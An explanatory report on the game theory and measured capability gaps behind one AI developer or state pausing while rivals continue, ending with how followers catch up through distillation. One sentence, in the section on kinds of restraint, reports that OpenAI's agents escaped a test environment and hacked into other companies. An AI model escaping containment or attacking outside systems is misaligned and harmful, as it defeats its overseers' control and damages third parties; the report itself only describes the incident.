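# What a frontier AI developer or state loses by holding back while rivals continue

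## What does an actor lose by holding back alone?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A small number of these companies, mostly American and Chinese, compete to build stronger models, and their governments treat the contest as a matter of national power. Many of the people doing this work worry that it is moving too fast to be safe. Any company or state could slow down or stop alone, but its rivals might continue, and it would then lose something. Developers, strategists and game theorists disagree widely about how much it would lose.

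The worry about slowing down alone became very public in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown. Their reason was that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, which The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* singles out as the key sentence. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, whoever slows alone risks "commercial, strategic and technological defeat".

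Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", in a passage that the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out to answer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can stand in for human thought at most tasks. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that late entrants to a market can use the pioneer's research and know more about what customers want, and that by some accounts they often do better than the pioneer. Their own analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, though they openly acknowledge that this may be false for AI.

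### Holding back what, and losing what

Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping while rivals do not. A developer can keep a finished model off the market, halt a training run, or stop using its own models internally to write code and help with research on their successors. These choices lead to quite different losses. A developer that withholds a finished model gives up sales but can keep working with the model. Anthropic was in this position in April 2026, when it revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Halting a training run means giving up gains in capability for as long as the halt lasts. OpenAI paused model training that summer, after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

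Internal use of AI is harder to see from outside. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. A developer that gave up this internal use would keep its products and customers but lose much of its speed. "Pause" can therefore refer to measures that cause quite different losses, and an estimate of one loss is little help in estimating the others.

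The loss also depends on whose interests we count. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They find this implausible but use it as a worst case, since a company's other motives will generally push it towards caution. For states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes self-interest to mean survival, prosperity or position among other states. An actor may also care most about how the world turns out. Askell and colleagues note that a developer could even finish a system it thinks worse than no system at all, if it expected the rival's winning system to be worse still. The same pause might then lose shareholders a lot of money but count as a gain by the founder's standards. Any estimate of the loss has to use one of these standards throughout.

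### The stag hunt

Game theorists usually price the loss with a game in which two players each choose once, without knowing what the other will do. The political scientist Robert Jervis took the story from Rousseau. If all the hunters keep their posts they catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. For Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the stag was mutual disarmament and the rabbit was arming. With AI the choice is between restraining and racing, and one side's results look like this:

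| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | R | S |
| **Race** | T | P |

Jervis's hunters rank the results R, T, P, S, from best to worst. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but they may still end up racing because each would rather race than hold back alone.

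Two differences do all the work. P − S is the loss from restraining alone: how much worse off an actor is for restraining, given that the other side races. R − T is the gain from matching restraint: how much better off it is for restraining, given that the other side restrains too. Let p be the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint is the better bet when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

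Askell and colleagues use the same inequality with other letters. Moving the terms in p to one side and those in (1 − p) to the other gives p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S), and therefore

p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The right-hand side is the least confidence in the rival at which restraint pays.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth R = 10 to an actor, racing while its rival restrains is worth T = 7, and mutual racing is worth P = 4. If restraining alone is worth S = 2, the actor loses 2 by restraining alone (P − S) and gains 3 by matching its rival's restraint (R − T). The threshold is then 2/5, so the actor should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 0.4, even if it thinks the rival slightly more likely to race than not. If S is −4 instead, the loss is 8 and the threshold rises to 8/11, about 0.73. The actor now needs odds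 of nearly three to one that its rival will restrain, although the values of mutual restraint and mutual racing haven't changed.

When an actor has no idea what its rival will do, the better bet is the equilibrium that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called "risk dominant" in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). If the players are alike, this is the choice with the higher average payoff when the rival is equally likely to hold back or race. Racing is risk dominant when the threshold is above one half, or equivalently when P − S exceeds R − T. With S = 2, restraint is worth 6 on average and racing 5.5, so restraint is risk dominant. With S = −4, restraint is worth only 3, so racing is risk dominant.

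Real rivals are seldom alike. For unequal players Harsanyi and Selten multiply: racing is risk dominant when

(P₁ − S₁)(P₂ − S₂) > (R₁ − T₁)(R₂ − T₂),

where the small numbers mark the two sides. This amounts to saying that the two sides' thresholds add up to more than 1. Pair the resilient actor above, with S = 2, with the fragile one, with S = −4. The losses multiply to 2 × 8 = 16 and the gains to 3 × 3 = 9, so racing is risk dominant for the pair, although restraint would be if both were resilient. The resilient side would have to get its own loss down from 2 to below 9/8 to tip the balance back. A leader can be quite safe and still find itself in a race because the other side is not.

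### The cost of being exploited

Scholars of arms races have long stressed the importance of S. Jervis called it the cost of being exploited, and thought that fear of it, more than anything else, drives the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. States can survive exploitation better than people can, because they are hard to destroy. Jervis quotes Adam Smith, who told a friend worried that war would ruin England that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation."

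A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and respond later. Jervis's example is the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the US margin of safety was wide enough to withstand a Soviet lead. Its advocates held that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". They disagreed about the size of S, the payoff from holding back while a rival continues, and the present dispute over AI is largely about the same question. How long a developer or state can safely wait depends on how far behind its followers are and how fast they catch up.

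Jervis also warns that if a state is safe because it is stronger than everyone else, the others feel threatened and arm. Cooperation has the best chance when a state would suffer little from being cheated and a great deal from a long arms race. Decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which may be very different from how vulnerable they are.

Askell and colleagues apply this idea to AI companies and call it "exposure". They list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: trust that the others will cooperate (p), a high value for mutual cooperation (R), low exposure to loss if the others do not reciprocate (S), little to gain from exploiting the others' caution (T), and a bad enough result if nobody is careful (P). They expect close competition to make cooperation less likely, since a small lead is easily lost. Their "exposure" covers both how likely the bad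 outcome is and how bad it would be. It is better to keep these separate in the formula above, because p already includes the likelihood.

The formula treats p as fixed, which probably makes restraint look worse than it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the fragile actor (S = −4) has a rival that would restrain with probability 0.5 after seeing it race and 0.7 after seeing it hold back, racing is worth 5.5 and restraint 5.8. Restraint is then the better choice, even though 0.7 is below the formula's threshold of 0.73. This only helps if the rival can see the restraint and believes it.

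### Compared with what?

When a rival races, a developer that holds back loses the difference between racing too (P) and restraining alone (S). In the example with S = 2, that loss is 2. People often make the wrong comparison. A developer may compare restraining alone with racing alone (T), which gives a loss of 5, but the rival races in the first case and restrains in the second, and the developer doesn't control which it does. A leading developer may also count the whole difference between its present lead and being overtaken as the loss from holding back. If a racing rival would erode part of that lead even if the leader raced too, restraint doesn't cause that part of the loss.

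Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, have a model in which the right comparison is easy to see. One of two equally placed countries will reach AGI first. The first gets A and the second gets B. If both race, each has an even chance of being first; a country that restrains alone has a smaller chance, x. The loss from restraining alone is then

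P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and restraint cuts a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 30%. The expected loss from restraint is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, whereas simply comparing winning with losing would give 6. Even if restraint made defeat certain, the expected loss would be only 3, because the country would have had no more than an even chance of winning if it raced. The model also includes the shared harm from a catastrophe, but this drops out of the difference because the model assumes the rival's racing causes the catastrophe either way. A clear front-runner starts with better odds and so could lose more, though a big enough lead might also survive a pause.

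Aschenbrenner's sentence about being months behind describes S but not P, and a country that races can also end up months behind. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's complaint that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but it also describes only S. To know how much America would lose through a moratorium, we would also need to know how large China's advantage, or America's, would be if both continued.

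Advocates of restraint often make a similar mistake by showing that everyone would be better off if everyone slowed down. This compares the payoff when everyone holds back (R) with the payoff when no one does (P), so it doesn't help an actor decide whether to hold back alone.

Comparing P with S shows what an actor loses by holding back alone, but it isn't enough to decide whether to hold back. In a 1903 British army memorandum quoted by Jervis, W. G. Nicholson considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If both built (P), Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no worse off. If only Russia built (S), Britain would be "much worse off". Nicholson was right to compare these two outcomes, and he favoured the railway. But he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build (R), and without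 it nobody could say how much trust in Russia would have justified waiting.

### When it is some other game

The threshold exists only when R exceeds T and P exceeds S. If T rises to 12 in the example with S = 2, racing is better whether the rival restrains (12 against 10) or races (4 against 2). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) holds that AI development has this structure. So does *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which measures a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On that measure, a pause always reduces a state's security by exactly the capability it forgoes, whatever the rival does and however intense the rivalry, because the rival's capability is the same whether or not the state pauses. This result follows because the measure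 leaves out any harm a state's racing does to itself.

If the payoffs include the shared danger from racing, then racing while a rival holds back (T) may be worth less than mutual restraint (R). On this ground, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the race can be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how the shared danger compares with the gain from racing.

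If S rises above P while R stays above T, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. With S = 5 in the example, an actor that holds back gets 10 rather than 7 if the rival also holds back, and 5 rather than 4 if the rival continues, so it loses nothing by restraining alone. Roussel and colleagues calculate the point at which restraint becomes the better choice for each side. They find that the two sides need not reach it at the same time, so a front-runner may do best to pause while the laggard does best to race.

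Both sides may also prefer racing together to holding back together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game like this. In each round, a player earned 2.4 for racing alone (T), 2 if both raced (P), 1 if both held back (R) and 0.6 for holding back alone (S). Only the risk that built up over the rounds could make mutual safety the better result.

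Much of the published argument is about which of these games the AI race is, but the answer does not fully settle whether an actor should hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that an agreement to stop is feasible, in game-theoretic terms, as long as the game is a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is indeed stable in a stag hunt once both sides are sure of each other, but the required confidence can be very high. If T is 9.9 in the example with S = 2, the game is still a stag hunt, but the threshold is 2/2.1, or about 0.95, and few developers or governments have ever been that sure of a rival.

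## How far behind the leaders are their followers?

A developer that pauses alone keeps its lead only until its followers reach the point where it stopped. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months and stay well ahead, but with a two-month lead it would spend most of that pause behind. Estimates of the gap published since late 2025 range from about two months to about ten, and two estimates for the same model differ by six months. Much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the gap. For general ability, the evidence suggests that the best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones.

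### Months behind and points behind

The capability lag is how long a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. Evaluators measure it by finding the day a leading model first scored as high as the follower's model. The scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch anchors this scale, which has no natural zero, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in mid-2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

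A model's lag behind the leaders can be measured in months or in points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026, scored 149.2 in the results Epoch AI published in September 2026. The first leading model to score that high was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, so V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind when it came out. It was also 12.5 points behind the best model then on sale, GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7.

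Dividing a gap in points by the leader's rate of improvement converts it to months. Epoch finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a 12.5-point gap is almost eleven months, well over the eight and a half months that the release dates give. The two estimates differ because leaders advance in jumps, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro one day before V4 Pro appeared. Before that release, the best score was 158.6, and the same calculation would have given eight months.

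The two measures also diverge when the leader speeds up. Eight months of progress amounted to 4 points at the old rate and amounts to more than 9 at the new one. Followers can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in what their models can do widens.

### The best models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). The gap averaged 7 points (interval 0 to 14). At times there was no gap, as when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

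In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. These figures seem inconsistent, because at 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would mean a lag of almost seven months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when a model has caught up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, it resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores. If the open-weight model beats an older leader in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counts it as having caught up, so a model that is very probably worse than an old leader can still count as its equal. When Epoch instead requires the open-weight model to have a higher score, the lag grows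 to six months. The gap in points doesn't include this 5% allowance. The remaining difference of about a month is small enough that the leaders' uneven jumps could explain it.

Ignoring small score differences can shorten a measured lag by months. In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, which puts K2.6 five months behind. If differences of under two points don't count, the lag runs from the next better model, GPT-5.2 Pro, on 11 December, and is just over four months. If GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 154.2 is also too close to count, the lag drops below two and a half months.

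For a developer weighing a pause, six months is the better central estimate for that period. Four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the test results. The 2025 figure is lenient in the same way, because Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126.

The newest estimate is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so an estimate made on release day shows the lag at its smallest. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was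 177 days behind.

Raschka also gives a lag of 95 days for Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July. By Epoch's scores, K3 was 133 days behind, even counting from its launch as a paid service, which came before Moonshot released the weights. So the choice of index can change a measured lag by more than a month. Raschka's three-month figure is therefore good evidence that the best open-weight model was close behind in late 2026, but weak evidence that the gap has halved since the spring.

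### The best Chinese models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so China's lag behind the United States is largely the same as the lag of open models behind closed ones. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that the lag between the countries is longer, averaging seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025 and ranging from four to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

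This average is far above the three months for open-weight models over almost the same period, probably because of two differences in method. Epoch counts two scores as equal here only if they are within one point of each other, which is usually stricter than the rule it used for open-weight models. The open-weight average also includes Meta's Llama models, which are American.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from the study of school exams, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from who answered what. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

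pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI's evaluation found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the leaders. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, so its findings should be treated with some care. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and its estimate is close to the eight and a half months derived from Epoch's separate scores.

CAISI's scale also gives a sense of how large that eight-month gap is. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

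Later Chinese models came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Kimi K3 followed in July, 4.4 months behind on Epoch's scores. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) on Arena, where users vote on models' work. But that win covered only one kind of task, and K3 still scored about 5 points below Fable 5 and 4 below GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

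Some analysts give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of test. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was 3% below GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark and 44% below it on a programming one. The percentage also has to shrink as models approach full marks on a test, even if the lag in time does not.

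A developer considering a pause needs to know how long its own best score will stand. These estimates don't quite answer this, because they measure how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. Epoch's scores and release dates can be used to calculate how long the record scores stood for American models from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro, excluding two that barely raised the record. The two record-holders since then, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were less than five months old when Epoch collected the scores, and no Chinese model had passed them.

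| Leading model | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Time the score stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 5.3 months |
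| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | none by 1 September 2026 | at least 5.9 months |

The lag can differ considerably depending on whether it is measured forward from the leader's model or back from the follower's. Kimi K2.5 scored between o3 and GPT-5, so its lag is 5.7 months when measured back to GPT-5, but o3's score had stood for more than nine months before being overtaken. The scores have errors of about two points either way, and any one row could be off by months. Still, a leader in this period usually had at least five months before a Chinese model overtook its score. These followers always had a leader ahead of them to learn from, and they might move more slowly behind one that had stopped.

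### Public tests and private ones

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI put it eight months behind. These assessments could differ without either having made a mistake, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report and CAISI included two whose tasks are not public. V4 Pro scored 74% to Opus 4.6's 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, but 44% to 60% on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

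A spring 2026 study of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The researchers divided each benchmark's scores into steps, mostly of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each step. The estimates are based on about 110 such crossings. On both public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and then grew.

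The researchers' explanation is that open-weight developers let test questions slip into the training data, train their models towards the tests, or both. Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks but only some of the training towards tests, because a developer can still train on the same kind of task. The large closed developers also have more varied data and more business customers, whose experience shows them where a model fails. The researchers therefore suspect that the gap is even wider in ordinary work, though they call this speculation.

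There are also reasons to think that eight to ten months is too long. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a model that is set up badly by its host scores below its real ability. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised the closed models' scores. All the benchmarks that the study classed as reasoning were private, so a weakness at reasoning would look the same as an effect of secrecy. CAISI's results raise the same doubt, since V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, a public set of hacking puzzles, solving 32% of them while Opus 4.6 solved 46%. Public scores very probably make the followers look better than they are, but it is hard to say by how much.

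### Particular skills

A follower can be close in general ability and a long way behind in a skill that matters. Kimi K3 is an example. A week after its launch, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models had to build working attacks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 did not do so in any.

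Lee and Barry (2026) estimated this kind of gap in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on that index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. CAISI's earlier comparison found a smaller gap. It rated GLM-5.2 about as good at cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, which was four months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The lag may have grown between June and October, but the two groups used different tests, which could easily explain the difference.

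The lag is similar in visual reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists September 2026 results in which open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag meant a large difference in performance.

A model that is behind the leaders can also still be good enough for a given purpose. In October, Epoch had GLM-5.3 work from security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users had not yet received. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A rival who wants that ability does not need to wait for the next six months of progress.

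### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags run from one release to another, but developers have their models for some time before they release them. If the leader holds a model back for h₁ months and the follower holds its own back for h₂, then

true lag = measured lag + h₁ − h₂.

If a leader waits five months to release a model and a follower waits one, a measured lag of six months between their releases means a real lag of ten. Outsiders rarely know how long either developer waited. For o3, part of the wait is on record, because Epoch dates the model's first publication to 20 December 2024, nearly four months before its release. If o3 was already as good in December as it was at release, a Chinese model took 13 months to pass it, rather than nine.

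Developers also keep some models from general sale, which can hide a large part of their lead in some skills and none of it in others. CAISI tested one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, alongside models on general sale. On ExploitBench, the browser-attack test later used on K3, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Including Mythos Preview therefore nearly doubles the lead over GLM-5.2, from 20 points to 36. On the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive, however, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview.

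Followers can hold models back too, so the correction could go either way. Epoch AI thinks its figure is more likely too small than too large, because the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. A developer that withholds a finished model will seem to lose its lead on every public index, even though it still has the model.

### The leaders' distance from one another

The leading American companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese followers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the ECI on 23 April 2026. Forty-seven days later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, a lead far smaller than the error in either score. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1.

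Leads this small can change with a single release. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. That is about 6 points above the line Epoch had fitted to earlier leaders, or five months of progress at the usual rate. An American developer that pauses for three months might well stay ahead of every Chinese company and still fall behind a competitor at home. The lag behind the United States therefore measures only the country's loss, not the developer's own.

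Some large American companies also trail the leaders. In August 2026, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2. Both were about six months behind the leaders and below Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. Google's best score that month, 157.1, was also just below K3's, though Google was back near the top by October. OpenAI and Anthropic alone accounted for the American lead over China that summer.

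### What each estimate can support

| Gap | Source | Use and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models: 3 months (1.1 to 5.3) | Epoch AI, October 2025 | A long-run average since 2023, with a lenient rule for catching up |
| Open-weight models: 4 months, or 6 by strict scores; 8 points | Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability in early 2026; the strict figure is the better central estimate |
| Open-weight models: 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones | Study of 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | Evidence that public scores flatter followers; a rough guide to how much |
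| Open-weight models in cybersecurity: 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Security questions only |
| Best open-weight model: 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 | The newest snapshot, from one index on one day |
| Chinese models: 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | How widely the lag varies over time |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro: about 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 | One model, on tests its developer did not choose |
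| GLM-5.2: about 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 | The same, for a later model |
| Chinese models: 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | The direction of change at most; does not convert into months |
| Leading American scores unbeaten by a Chinese model for 5 to 9 months | Dates and scores from Epoch AI, 2025 and 2026 | How long a score lasts while the leaders keep going |
| Anthropic behind OpenAI: about 7 weeks | Dates and scores from Epoch AI, spring 2026 | What a single company risks by pausing, as opposed to its country |

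## How do followers catch up, and could a developer that paused do the same?

The best Chinese developers stay roughly half a year behind the best American ones with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers make up part of the difference by learning from the leaders: they train on the leaders' outputs (distillation), download open models, read papers, hire experienced staff and sometimes steal. A leader that paused could use some of these routes when it started again, and it would have far more chips than most followers do. But its rivals' terms of service would prohibit distillation, the most disputed route.

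### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In ordinary training it sees only the token that actually came next, x, and its error is

−log q(x),

where q(x) is the probability it gave to that token. In distillation as researchers first defined it, the student tries to match the probability p(a) that the teacher gives to every possible token a, and its error is

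−Σₐ p(a) log q(a).

After "The capital of Australia is", the text shows only "Canberra". The teacher model might give "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 8% and "banana" almost zero, so the student model also learns which wrong answers are more plausible.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested how much distillation helps, using student and teacher models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a computing threshold that rose with the student's size. With enough data or computing, ordinary training did at least as well. Distillation therefore saved resources but did not raise the limit on what a student could learn.

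Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all its probabilities, so a follower has to train on the model's written answers instead. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. American developers pay human experts large sums to write such solutions, which a stronger model supplies for much less.

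Such examples are most useful for getting a model started on a new kind of task. The strongest models learn difficult work through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works only if some attempts succeed. A model that solves one problem in 10,000 learns nothing from almost all its attempts. If a few thousand worked examples raise its success rate to one in 20, it can improve from there by itself.

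The follower has to do the rest of the work itself. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that reinforcement learning has to use attempts by the model being trained, and that generating them takes most of the computing. The follower also needs well-made tasks and reliable ways of marking them, which it can't get by querying a rival's model.

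Students also tend to lose some of the teacher's ability, and they lose more of it in some skills than in others. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller Qwen models, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
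| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's ability on MATH but less than half on the science questions. *Probing to Refine* (2026) found that distilled models also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a problem. For example, a student that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 may often fail at 3 + 2 = 5.

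A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, reports that developers of fully open models have had similar trouble using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. The student also lags behind its teacher, since a student trained on answers from March learns what its teacher could do in March.

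A student model can still outperform its teacher. Some students in the scaling experiments did, and Interconnects attributes a period when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus largely to good distillation from Opus. But a follower generally has to add something of its own to pass the leader.

### Is distillation the main reason the gap is small?

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The companies allegedly spread millions of requests across many accounts, cloud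 providers and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies accept that distillation is common in legitimate work but call this campaign malicious.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusation was groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the companies. In July the ministry had gone further. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

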